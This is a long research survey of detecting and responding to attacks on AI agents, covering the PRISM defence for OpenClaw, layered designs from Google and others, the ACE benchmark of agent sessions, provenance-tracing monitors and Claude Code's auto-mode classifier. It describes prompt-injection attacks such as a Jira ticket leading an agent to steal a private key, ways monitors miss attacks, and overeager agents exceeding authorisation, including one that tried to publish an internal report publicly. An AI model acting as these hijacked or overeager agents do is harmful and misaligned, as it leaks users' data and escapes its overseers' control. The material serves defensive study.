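| Full PRISM | 42 (95.5%) | 5 (13.9%) | 15.8 s |

The largest gain comes in the last row, where blocked attacks rise from 24 to 42. This increase of 18 equals the number of tool-abuse cases. The proxy handled all 18 of these cases and all 15 permitted uses correctly, and the last two configurations got the same 40 of the 47 sequences right. The whole gain therefore comes from fixed policy rules about who may call which tool and which commands are too dangerous to run.

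The percentages depend heavily on the mix of cases. The plugin and scanner blocked 24 of the 44 attacks, or 54.5%, but that total includes 18 tool-abuse cases that only the proxy was there to stop. Without those cases, they blocked 24 of 26, or 92%. Including tool use lowers the false positive rate as well. All five false alarms fell among the 21 benign sequences, a rate of 24%, and adding the 15 permitted tool uses brings the overall rate down to 13.9%. An operator whose agents read many documents about security might see a rate closer to 24%.

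The language model added little accuracy in this test and caused most of the delay. Full PRISM got 71 of the 80 cases right when Li ran it with no model available, 73 with Qwen3, and 74 with prewritten verdicts. The median case took 1.8 milliseconds with full PRISM, so the delay affects the minority of cases that reach the model.

The scan runs in a hook that only observes, so the effect of a slow scan in a live agent would depend on whether OpenClaw waits for such hooks. If it does, the user could be delayed by about 15 seconds. Otherwise, the model could read the ticket and propose its next action before the scan returns a verdict.

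Li wrote the test cases as well as the defence, so they are not a random sample of real attacks, and Li calls the results preliminary. Even with a random sample, blocking 42 of 44 attacks would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The tests also fed events to the hooks without running a complete OpenClaw agent, so they don't show how many of the attacks would have fooled the model. They also don't measure the separate effects of the risk score, the filter for secrets and the file monitor. Li lists removing each of these parts as a future experiment.

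### What PRISM leaves to others

Li states several limits of PRISM's design. New or adaptive attacks may get past both stages of the scanner. The policy rules help only if someone keeps the lists of permitted tools, protected folders and trusted sites up to date. The check on file paths compares names and doesn't resolve links between files, so it can't replace a sandbox. PRISM also controls only traffic that passes through its own hooks and proxy, and Li recommends combining it with host isolation, limits on network access and separate management of secrets.

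PRISM also depends on OpenClaw's hooks, which can change. OpenClaw's *Removed surfaces and replacements* records that in August 2026 the project removed the hook that ran before a sub-agent started, leaving only hooks that observe sub-agents after launch. Developers could rewrite their plugins to block the tool call that starts a sub-agent instead. If a plugin still uses a removed hook, OpenClaw logs a warning and doesn't run the plugin's code for that hook, so an operator who missed the warning could believe that a check was still working.

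OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* adds that listing a hook does not guarantee that every way of running an agent triggers it. It also warns that plugins run inside OpenClaw's main process and that their permissions are not a sandbox. Another plugin in that process could be malicious, but Li assumes that the process is sound. *ClawKeeper* (2026), another defence for OpenClaw, combines a plugin with a separate watcher, partly because plugins are hard to move to other agents.

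### Two other layouts

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Ant Group and Tsinghua University, starts its checks earlier in an agent's run than PRISM does. It divides the agent's lifecycle into five stages (initialisation, input, inference, decision and execution) and assigns a layer of defence to each. The paper demonstrates attacks on OpenClaw but does not measure how well its proposed defences work.

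At initialisation, the first layer analyses plugins, checks their signatures and rejects unsafe settings. The second layer handles input. It ranks trusted instructions above outside text and uses a small model to spot commands in content that should contain only information. During inference, the third layer checks new memories before the agent saves them and keeps verified snapshots, so that an operator can restore a clean state after an attack. The fourth layer examines the agent's plan before it acts. It uses fixed rules, such as a ban on sending data from a given folder to the network, and a second model that compares each step with the user's request. The fifth layer covers execution. It uses the operating system to confine the agent, watches for dangerous sequences of actions, reverses damage where possible and asks a person to approve irreversible steps.

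The fourth layer would address the Jira attack most directly. PRISM's rules check whether a tool, path or destination is allowed, but not whether the action makes sense for the task. A language model that compares the plan with the request could detect the mismatch, even if nobody had protected the key folder. But that model would also read text that an attacker may have influenced, so its verdict could be wrong too.

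Deng and colleagues set out which layers address each of 15 threats. Ten have only one layer against them, and none has more than two. Only the inference layer addresses memory poisoning, for example. The design can still provide defence in depth, because a real attack often involves several of the threats in turn. The Jira attack begins as a prompt injection, becomes a hijacked goal and ends in data theft, so three layers would each have a chance to stop it. A false memory that only makes an agent give bad advice might face just one layer.

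*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes two layers of defence, divided by how they work. The first is a policy engine outside the model, which intercepts each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. For example, it might block any purchase above $500 and ask about those between $100 and $500. It can also take earlier steps into account, such as by requiring approval for an external email after the agent has read data from a suspicious source.

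Such rules are predictable and easy to test, but they can't always separate good actions from bad ones. Sending an email after reading a document, an example from Díaz and colleagues, may be what the user asked for or may be data theft. The second layer uses AI models to make these judgements. Google trains the main model on examples of attacks, uses smaller models to classify inputs and outputs, and suggests having a model predict whether a plan will have a bad outcome. Díaz and colleagues say these methods can't give guarantees, so they should not be the only protection for critical or irreversible actions.

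Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes checks at several points in a run of Gemini, its AI assistant. Classifiers filter out emails and files that contain malicious instructions, and the system surrounds the remaining content with reminders to keep to the user's task. It does not display external images and removes suspicious links, since either could carry data to an attacker. It may also ask the user to confirm some actions, such as deleting calendar events, and it notifies users when a defence has been triggered.

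*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains that fixed rules also let Google respond to new attacks faster, because changing the policy engine's configuration takes less time than retraining a model. Google simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with each defence switched on and then off, but Gavish does not publish the resulting success rates. Li has yet to run this experiment for several parts of PRISM.

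### Shared checks, different names

PRISM and *Taming OpenClaw* divide the agent's run by time, into five phases and five stages respectively, while Google divides the defences by method, into two layers. Because the schemes divide different things, comparing their individual checks is more useful than counting their parts.

| Moment | PRISM | Deng and colleagues | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent runs | No vetting of plugins | Plugin analysis, signatures, checks on settings | Training the model against attacks |
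| Outside text arrives | Rules, then a local model | "Semantic firewall" | Content classifiers |
| The model reads its context | Added warning | Ranking of instructions by trust | Reminders around the content |
| The agent forms a plan | None | Fixed rules and a second model | A model that predicts harmful outcomes |
| A tool is about to run | Rules and risk score | Limits set by the operating system, human approval | Policy engine, user confirmation |
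| Output leaves | Filter for secrets | Control of network traffic | Removal of images and suspicious links |

Several rows describe nearly the same thing. A semantic firewall, a content classifier and PRISM's scanner all check whether outside text contains instructions. PRISM's warning and Google's reminders both tell the model to ignore such instructions, and rely on it to comply. All three designs also place a check outside the model just before an action takes effect. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence built around this one checkpoint on 47 attack scenarios with six models. Between 17% and 83% of attacks were stopped without the defence, and at most 91.5% with it.

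Some differences between the architectures are substantive. Only PRISM keeps a running score that expires, although a Google policy that considers the agent's previous actions can serve a similar purpose. *Taming OpenClaw* goes furthest in protecting memory, with snapshots that allow recovery after a detector misses an attack. Google can retrain its own model, whereas someone who runs OpenClaw on another company's model has to work around that model's weaknesses.

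Google's division between fixed rules and AI judgement also needs care when applied to PRISM, because PRISM has two sets of fixed rules that differed in accuracy. Its text rules always give the same text the same score, yet they wrongly flagged 9 of 14 benign samples. Its policy rules made no mistakes on 33 cases. The text rules infer a passage's purpose from its wording, while the policy rules check facts such as who owns a session and whether a tool is on the list.

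## What does a detector need to see?

PRISM's policy rules can check who owns a session because OpenClaw passes that information to its hooks. A sensor placed elsewhere would receive different evidence about the same run. In the Jira attack, operating system records would show a program opening a key file and then connecting to another machine, but not that the user had only asked for a summary. The runtime's records would include the request. They might not show the theft, though, if the agent ran a script that read the key.

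### Four places to collect evidence

| Place | What it reveals | What it misses | Who could tamper with it | Can it block in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent process | The user's request, context, memory and proposed tool calls | What a program does after a tool starts it; tools that bypass the check | Other code in the process, or anyone who can change the agent's settings | Yes, if the runtime waits for the check |
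| Gateway between the agent and its model or tools | Messages on that route, with tool names, parameters and results | Local files, shell commands and direct connections; often the user's request | Whoever administers the gateway or the network | Yes, for traffic on that route |
| The agent's local logs | Prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results for a whole session | Anything the agent does not log | Anyone who can write to the user's files, possibly including the agent | No, because the action usually comes first |
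| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections made | The request and the purpose of each action | Someone with control of the system's core | Yes, for fixed rules |

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) compares three of these places, leaving out local logs. AARM is a specification for systems that check an agent's actions before they take effect. Based on design judgement rather than measurements, Errico rates checks inside the process highest for context and checks in the operating system highest for resistance to bypass.

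A check inside the process, such as one of PRISM's hooks, can compare a proposed action with everything the model has read. But other code in the same process poses a risk, and attackers can also exploit the hooks themselves. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) examines attackers who control an update to an agent's hooks and use it to run their own commands.

A gateway runs outside the agent, so a hijacked agent can't simply switch it off. If the gateway fails, tool calls fail too, which is safer than letting them through unchecked. The protection disappears if the agent can bypass the gateway, for example with a shell command that opens its own connection. Errico considers gateways easy to add because developers only have to change the address of the tool server. At Uber, however, Li and colleagues found that gateways require changes to the agent applications, don't work with streamed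 responses and leave out context that a detector needs, so they built their sensor to read local logs instead.

Coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code already store their sessions on the user's machine, and a sensor can read these records without changing the agent. How far the records can be trusted depends on who can edit them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which describes a tool for finding unapproved agents on company computers, recommends running the sensor with system privileges and never trusting a report folder that an ordinary user could have created. It also recommends that each report list what the sensor couldn't inspect, so that nobody takes an empty report to mean there are no agents. Records can also change on their way to the security team. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing the events a client sent with those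 that arrived, which would reveal losses in transit but not a false entry in the original log.

To open files, start other programs or use the network, a program must send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, defenders can use eBPF to run small programs inside the kernel that record system calls, and kernel security hooks can refuse the calls. The agent can't avoid these controls without breaking into the kernel or running somewhere else. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a system that tracks an agent's processes and files this way, therefore treats the kernel as trusted and the agent's own software as untrusted. A kernel rule can protect a folder but can't determine whether an email fits the user's request, so Errico doesn't accept kernel monitoring alone as meeting the specification.

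Companies that use a vendor-hosted agent control none of these places. They can attach only the checks the vendor allows, and they rely on the vendor to run those checks before each action.

### How ACE compared the evidence

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of evidence matters. They built Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE), a collection of 4,047 agent sessions with matching records from the application and the operating system. In each session, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on a task through the Claude Code command-line program, inside a fresh container (an isolated software environment). The tool strace recorded up to 15 kinds of system call, averaging about 3,500 events per session. The researchers also saved the agent's transcript and the list of tools its servers offered.

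ACE has 17 threat models, most of which pair a delivery method with a goal, such as a poisoned file that leads to stolen credentials. King and colleagues sorted the attacks into 12 mechanics according to what a sensor could observe. For example, an injected shell command counts as the same mechanic whether the instruction arrives in a file, a web page, a saved memory or the user's own prompt.

The researchers counted a session as an attack only if an automatic check of the recorded evidence confirmed that the attack had its intended effect. They dropped 396 sessions in which the agent used the poisoned material but the effect was unconfirmed. This left 1,358 attack sessions and 2,293 negative ones. The negatives include 1,002 sessions with a planted attack that the agent never triggered, and 66 with attacks that neither kind of record could reveal.

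They then scored ten detectors on the application evidence, the system calls, and both together:

- AdaBoost and XGBoost, which combine many small decision trees
- TabPFN and TabICL, which are pretrained to find patterns in tables of numbers
- three Qwen language models, which judged sessions after reading 14 examples
- three smaller language models that the researchers fine-tuned on ACE

The first four receive numerical summaries, with 29 numbers for the application and 57 for the system calls. The language models receive the evidence as text.

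King and colleagues ran two tests. For familiar attacks, they divided the sessions into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so every mechanic appeared in both training and testing. For unseen attacks, they grouped the mechanics into seven families, trained without one family and then tested on it. A detector tested on credential theft, for example, had not been trained on it. They also held back benign sessions from the same tool servers, so a detector couldn't do well just by recognising a server. The second test is harder and gives a better idea of how a detector would handle an attack its developers hadn't anticipated.

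### What the detectors scored

On familiar attacks, all ten detectors did best with both kinds of evidence. XGBoost, for example, reached an AUROC of 0.988. Scores were lower on unseen attack families, but seven of the ten detectors still did best with both.

| Detector | Application evidence | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
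| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |
| Falco's standard rules | – | 0.572 | – |

All ten detectors scored higher with system calls than with application evidence. Adding system calls to application evidence also improved every detector's score, and the 95% confidence interval for each improvement excluded zero. The benefit of adding application evidence to system calls is less certain. It raised XGBoost's score from 0.750 to 0.850, but those scores have standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.06.

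More evidence can also make a detector worse. The fine-tuned Llama model had the best score on unseen attack families, 0.922, when it used system calls alone, but its score fell to 0.791 when application text was added. King and colleagues think the model learned details of that text that didn't carry over to new attacks.

Falco, a widely used open-source program, applies fixed rules to activity on Linux servers. The researchers adapted the rules that ACE's records could support and scored each session by the number of rules it triggered. At Falco's normal setting, where any triggered rule raises an alarm, it flagged every session, benign or malicious. Its standard rules treat starting a shell, reading password-related files and writing hidden temporary files as suspicious on a server, but Claude Code does all three in ordinary work. A few rules were more useful, such as the one for connections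 to unusual ports, which occurred in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of benign ones. An operator could build on such rules, so the result is stronger evidence against Falco's defaults than against fixed rules in general.

Simple thresholds work poorly because the number of programs started in benign and malicious sessions differed only at the extremes. The median was seven in both groups. At the 99th percentile, benign sessions started 63 programs and malicious ones started 23,453.

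### Attacks that leave different traces

King and colleagues also averaged the ten detectors' scores for each mechanic, using the test on familiar attacks.

| Attack mechanic | Attack sessions | Application evidence | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command injection | 264 | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| Direct reading of credentials | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Hidden exfiltration through logging | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
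| Resource exhaustion | 109 | 0.915 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Audit-log poisoning | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Tampering with a tool's schema | 85 | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 |
| Prompt injection in tool metadata | 113 | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 |
| Injected retrieval references | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Writing output the attacker specified | 162 | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| Exfiltration by network redirect | 37 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
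| Preference manipulation | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| Persistence over several stages | 24 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.982 |

In hidden exfiltration through logging, a tool reads credentials and writes them to a log while the agent continues its task. Neither step appears in the transcript, so detectors with application evidence scored 0.586, little better than guessing. Detectors with system calls scored 0.976 because those calls record the tool opening one file and writing to another.

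Injected retrieval references show the opposite pattern. The attack manipulates text the agent retrieves, which leaves a trace in the transcript but causes no distinctive activity in the operating system. Application evidence scored 0.906 and system calls 0.703. A defender with only one kind of evidence would therefore do well against one of these attacks and poorly against the other. With both kinds, the average score was above 0.75 for all 12 mechanics, although some groups are small.

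Checking tools before the agent runs cannot replace either record. King and colleagues tested a Cisco scanner that checks tool descriptions and schemas for known warning signs. They ran it on 1,871 sessions from the part of ACE that tests tampered servers. It caught 116 of 731 attacks (15.9%) and flagged 16.3% of the other sessions. Of the 82 malicious server modifications, 52 changed what a tool did without changing its description.

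### How far the results carry

The best score, 0.922, probably overstates what a defender could expect. The fine-tuned Llama model that achieved it read the actual network addresses and temporary file paths in each session, and ACE's attacks sent data to addresses reserved for testing and documentation, which a real attacker wouldn't use. When the researchers hid these addresses and most temporary paths in both training and testing, the score fell to 0.759. Hiding them also removed legitimate clues about where data went, so the artificial addresses may not explain the whole drop. The lower score is close to the 0.750 that XGBoost achieved from counts alone.

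The labelling may also favour detectors that use system calls. Of the 141 malicious modifications in ACE, 70 counted as successful only on the basis of system calls, so system calls helped determine the labels and were also given to the detectors as input. King and colleagues partly addressed this by separately analysing 239 attacks with effects visible in the application. On unseen families, the fine-tuned language models and the two pretrained table models still did better with system calls.

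Application evidence may be more useful than the scores suggest. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) argues that attacks through MCP mainly change the content of tool calls, not their structure, but four of ACE's detectors received only structural summaries of the application evidence. The language models read the content and still scored no higher than 0.722 with application evidence on unseen families. However, the user's prompt was blank in some of the records they read. Comparing the user's request with the agent's action would expose the Jira attack, but ACE is a weak test of that method because of these missing prompts.

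Most of the evidence comes from one agent program, Claude Code. To test another, the researchers wrote a small agent and recorded 592 sessions of it running the model Devstral 2. They trained or prompted four detectors on ACE sessions and tested them on attacks of the same family in the new agent. Qwen3-80B scored 0.998, Llama 0.849, XGBoost 0.842 and TabPFN only 0.662. TabPFN had relied on a count of temporary files. Claude Code always creates some, but the new agent created none in 57% of sessions. An operator who changes agents may therefore have to retrain a detector even if the attacks stay the same.

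ACE's detectors judge a session after it ends, so their scores don't measure how many attacks they could have stopped. The study also assumes that its sensor, strace, is intact, although strace ran in the same container as the agent and a malicious agent might try to interfere with it. Using one container per session made it easy to tell which agent caused each system call. King and colleagues leave harder cases to future work, including agents that share a machine without containers and agents built into code editors.

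### Linking events across steps and agents

ACE's numerical summaries record how often events happened, but not which event led to which. An investigator may therefore know that a key file was open and that data left the machine, but not whether the same instruction caused both. *ChainWatch* (2026) analyses an agent's tool calls as a sequence, because steps that look harmless individually can together form a recognisable attack. According to the paper, the published tests of three earlier MCP defences included no multi-step attacks.

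Order alone is weak evidence that one event caused another, since unrelated events also follow one another. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) adds links based on provenance, the record of where something came from. It links a stored value's write to a later read of the same value, and a tool result containing an identifier to a later call that uses it. These links can span many steps, but only if the runtime logs the details needed to trace them.

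*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) links an agent's exchanges with its model to its actions in the operating system, observing both from outside the agent. It captures messages to the model just before encryption and replies just after decryption. It also records system calls by the agent and any program the agent starts. It matches the two records by tracking which program started which, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and finding the same file names, addresses or commands in both. A second language model then reads the combined record.

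AgentSight's one attack test used a web page with a hidden instruction to send a system's password file to a server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model detected that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. This one success shows that the method can work, but not how often it would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. The tool slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

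AgentSight can lose track of a delayed attack. If a hijacked agent schedules a malicious script to run every hour, the operating system's scheduler starts the script later, so the script isn't a descendant of the agent's process and falls outside the time window. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving each exchange with the model a label and attaching it to the files the agent writes. A program that later opens one of those files inherits the label. When a new prompt arrives, AgentLoupe starts a new label and records its connection to the old one, so that unrelated work doesn't merge into one chain.

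Bao and colleagues traced a scheduled script back to the exchange that created it and linked a poisoned instruction file to the later session in which the agent followed it. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. The researchers haven't measured how often labels spread too far or miss a real connection.

Cross-layer semantic flow reconstruction combines these links into a graph and looks for suspicious paths through it. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, a system that records messages between agents alongside program, file and network activity. AScope scores events higher if they involve secrets, risky operations or untrusted destinations. It then sends the highest-scoring chains of events to a language model, which checks whether the actions fit the user's request, whether sensitive data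 leaves for an untrusted destination, and whether an agent gains permissions it shouldn't have.

Cai and colleagues tested AScope on ten attack scenarios they had written, labelling the malicious paths and nodes by hand. A node is an agent, program, file or network address. AScope found 55 of 72 malicious nodes with two false alarms, for an F1 score of 85.3%. It did worse at finding complete paths, recovering 13 of 23 with three false alarms, for an F1 score of 66.7%. Part of an attack may be enough to raise an alert, but an investigator needs the whole path to learn how the attack began. When the same language model received the raw logs without the graph, its F1 score for nodes was 21.9%, which suggests that organising the evidence mattered more than the model's capability. All ten scenarios contained attacks, so the test doesn't show how AScope would behave on ordinary work.

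A second test used 645 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection that has no operating-system records. AScope and an existing detector called AlignmentCheck each caught 284 of 288 successful attacks. But AScope flagged 81 of the other 357 runs (22.7%), while AlignmentCheck flagged 35 (9.8%). Cai and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to injections that had reached the agent but failed. Operating-system records might help separate failed attacks from successful ones, but this test could not show whether they do. Depending on the language model, AScope took 52 to 197 seconds to analyse a scenario of about 2,000 log entries, which is too slow for checking each action before it happens.

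AgentSight, AgentLoupe and AScope all pass their findings to a language model. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that such a monitor still reads text the agent controls, even when it runs outside the agent. The second model in *Taming OpenClaw* has the same weakness.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes a system that builds a graph of what the user has authorised from the prompt and the list of tools, in a separate context that contains no fetched content. The system compares this with a second graph showing where the agent's decisions came from. In a flight-booking example, it lets the agent check a calendar because that could help with the booking, but blocks a visit to an unrelated web page. The comparison can't help much when a user tells the agent to do whatever an email asks, because the email's instructions then count as authorised. The system excludes such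 cases.

Attackers can also spread their attempts across several agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives an invented example of 100 malicious requests spread over 45 agents. About 1% of each agent's traffic is malicious, so no agent reaches a 3% alarm threshold. Pooling the traffic wouldn't help, because the overall rate is also about 1%. The defender can see the pattern only by grouping the requests by sender, which shows that 20 accounts each made exactly five. This requires records that identify accounts the same way across all agents.

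## How does a detection become a response?

A response layer first combines the signals it receives and compares them with a threshold or policy. It then chooses a response and records it. Better designs also use the outcome to correct the detectors.

### From verdict to action

Auto mode, a permission setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, goes through all these stages. A classifier approves or refuses the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode has been the default on most subscription plans since August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads, searches and edits inside the project go ahead unchecked, while shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier. The classifier is a language model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out tool results because hostile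 text enters through them. It also leaves out the agent's own explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision.

Claude Code's classifier has two stages. The first is fast, gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning, and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input and reasons before giving its own verdict. Claude Code blocks the action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage let through.

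| | Benign actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as using a credential the agent happened to find. Requiring both stages to flag an action before blocking it cut false blocks about twentyfold but roughly tripled the misses. Blocking an action when either of two detectors flags it would reduce misses but increase false blocks.

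These rates depend heavily on the test cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 scenarios that varied how vague the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Vague requests are hard for this classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

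The next stage turns the combined verdict into a decision. Many designs, including PRISM, respond mildly to low scores and strictly to high ones. This makes sense if low-scoring attacks are less dangerous, but *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found no sign of that in two production detectors. The attacks they missed succeeded 39–44% of the time, compared with 37–46% for the ones they caught. A policy can instead base the response on what the action could do. Auto mode, for example, is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

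A useful record includes the reason for a decision, because someone will later need to judge whether the decision was right. Anthropic and Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, used such judgements to improve Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared those that succeeded. Anthropic then gave auto mode's classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A fix can cause new errors like these, so Uber reruns its benchmarks before changing a model or prompt in its own detector.

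### What each response costs

| Response | Speed | Can it be reversed? | Cost of a mistaken response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Immediate, but stops nothing | Nothing to reverse | Storage, and private data kept for longer |
| Warn the model | Before the model reads the text | Yes | Some distraction from the task |
| Redact | Before the model reads or stores the text | Only if the runtime keeps the original | The agent works from incomplete information |
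| Block the action | Before the action takes effect | Yes, by allowing a retry | A retry, or a failed task |
| Ask a person | Seconds to hours | Yes, until the approved action runs | An interruption, and less attention to the next question |
| End the session | Immediate | Partly, by restarting | Lost work |
| Revoke credentials | Minutes to days | No, the owner has to issue new ones | Failures in every system that used the old ones |

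Milder responses suit uncertain verdicts but achieve less. Claude Code, for instance, adds a warning to tool results that seem to contain injected instructions, but the warning only helps if the model heeds it. Revoking a credential works even after it has been stolen, but a company that revoked credentials on every suspicion would keep breaking its own software.

How much a mistaken block disrupts a task depends on what the agent does next. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, a company can connect an outside detector that checks each proposed tool call. If the detector flags a call, the agent stops and tells the user that their message was blocked. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to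 an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do.

Retries also help a hijacked agent. Claude Code therefore stops after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, and hands control to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on who has to deal with it. *Detecting Shadow AI* estimates that a false alarm takes a security analyst a few minutes, whereas a notice that the user must acknowledge interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. The paper also says that a detector loses its users' trust within a day if it interrupts every software build.

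### Asking a person

When a detector's verdict is uncertain, the system can ask a human to approve the action. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that people may approve the requests without reviewing them, which creates an illusion of oversight.

Anthropic's data support the warning. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

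The testers worked in a test environment with no real projects to protect, and Anthropic had a product to promote, so the gap may be smaller in practice. The decline within sessions is harder to attribute to the setting. Li and colleagues saw similar habits at Uber, where some employees approve more than 50 actions in a session and many others turn approval off.

People pay more attention to some questions than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan covers many actions at once and comes up less often. A response layer could therefore save its questions for decisions that matter and that the user can understand. In the Jira attack, telling the user that the agent has read a private key and is now trying to contact an unfamiliar site would give them a reason to refuse, while "Allow this web request?" would not.

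A request for approval also has to reach the user. Cursor's *Hooks*, the documentation for the coding agent's extension points, notes that the general hook that runs before tool calls accepts "ask" as an answer but doesn't enforce it. A developer who relied on it could wrongly believe that users were reviewing actions.

### When the detector fails

A check that runs before every action will sometimes crash, time out or return an unreadable answer. A defence fails open if the action then goes ahead, and fails closed if it does not. Failing open keeps the agent working, but lets actions run unchecked whenever the check fails. A defence that fails closed prevents this, though a faulty detector can then stop the agent from working.

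Copilot Studio fails open by default, so a tool runs if the outside detector doesn't respond within one second. An administrator can choose to block on errors instead. Cursor also lets an action proceed if a hook crashes, times out or returns invalid output, unless the developer sets the hook to fail closed. In the Cursor forum thread *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user described a hook whose output was meant to block a command but was badly formatted, so Cursor ran the command. Cursor's staff replied that failing open was the wrong default for security hooks.

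*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) uses the opposite default. It asks a language model whether a user's prompt contains secrets or confidential information before the prompt reaches a coding agent, and it blocks the prompt if the model fails or takes longer than 10 seconds. The researchers reason that a leaked secret can't be recalled, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. In a test of 927 prompts, PolicyGuard stopped 355 of 368 sensitive ones and flagged 17 of 559 harmless ones.

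The time limit matters as much as the default. PolicyGuard's median answer took 0.67 seconds, but 5% took longer than 2.4 seconds. If a detector this slow had to answer within a second in a system that fails open, between 5% and 50% of actions would go ahead without a verdict. The format of the answers can also cause problems. About 10% of the model's answers in the test were not in the required format. Blocking all of them would have stopped many harmless prompts, so the researchers used a fallback method to extract the decisions.

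When a check fails, some systems still allow certain actions. If Claude Code's classifier is overloaded or returns an unreadable answer, the agent can't take the action being checked, but it can still read, search and edit files in its working folder, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*. If the conversation has become too long for the classifier, Claude Code asks the user, or aborts the run if nobody is there. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions whenever a check fails. It keeps a short list of emergency actions authorised in advance, such as stopping or calling for help, because a robot that can't stop would itself be dangerous.

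### How Uber's ADR works

Uber's Agentic AI Detection and Response system (ADR) mostly responds after the fact. Li and colleagues, who published it in May 2026, designed it to work like a security operations centre, where analysts screen a stream of alerts and investigate the few that look serious.

The sensor runs once an hour on employees' computers and takes about 0.2 seconds. It rebuilds each session from the agent's local logs and lists the connected tool servers and installed software packages, which show what the agent could have done.

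A detector then examines the session in two tiers. In the first, GPT-4o follows a short prompt to look for warning signs, such as requests involving credentials or risky combinations of ordinary steps. This tier is supposed to clear only plainly benign sessions and send any doubtful ones to the second.

In the second tier, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the remaining sessions. It can consult three sources and decides for itself which ones a case needs:

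- the source code of a tool, which shows what the tool does regardless of its description
- a library of known attack techniques, with advice on recognising each one
- Uber's security policies

A separate system, the Explorer, looks for weaknesses before deployment. One agent proposes variations on known attacks, a second tries them in an isolated environment, and a third adds the most useful ones to the library of techniques. The Explorer ranks each variation by a fitness score, F = ε × σ × τ^1.2, where ε is how far the attack progresses, σ is how natural it looks and τ is how much damage it could do. The exponent gives damage extra weight, so doubling τ multiplies the score by about 2.3, compared with 2 for ε or σ.

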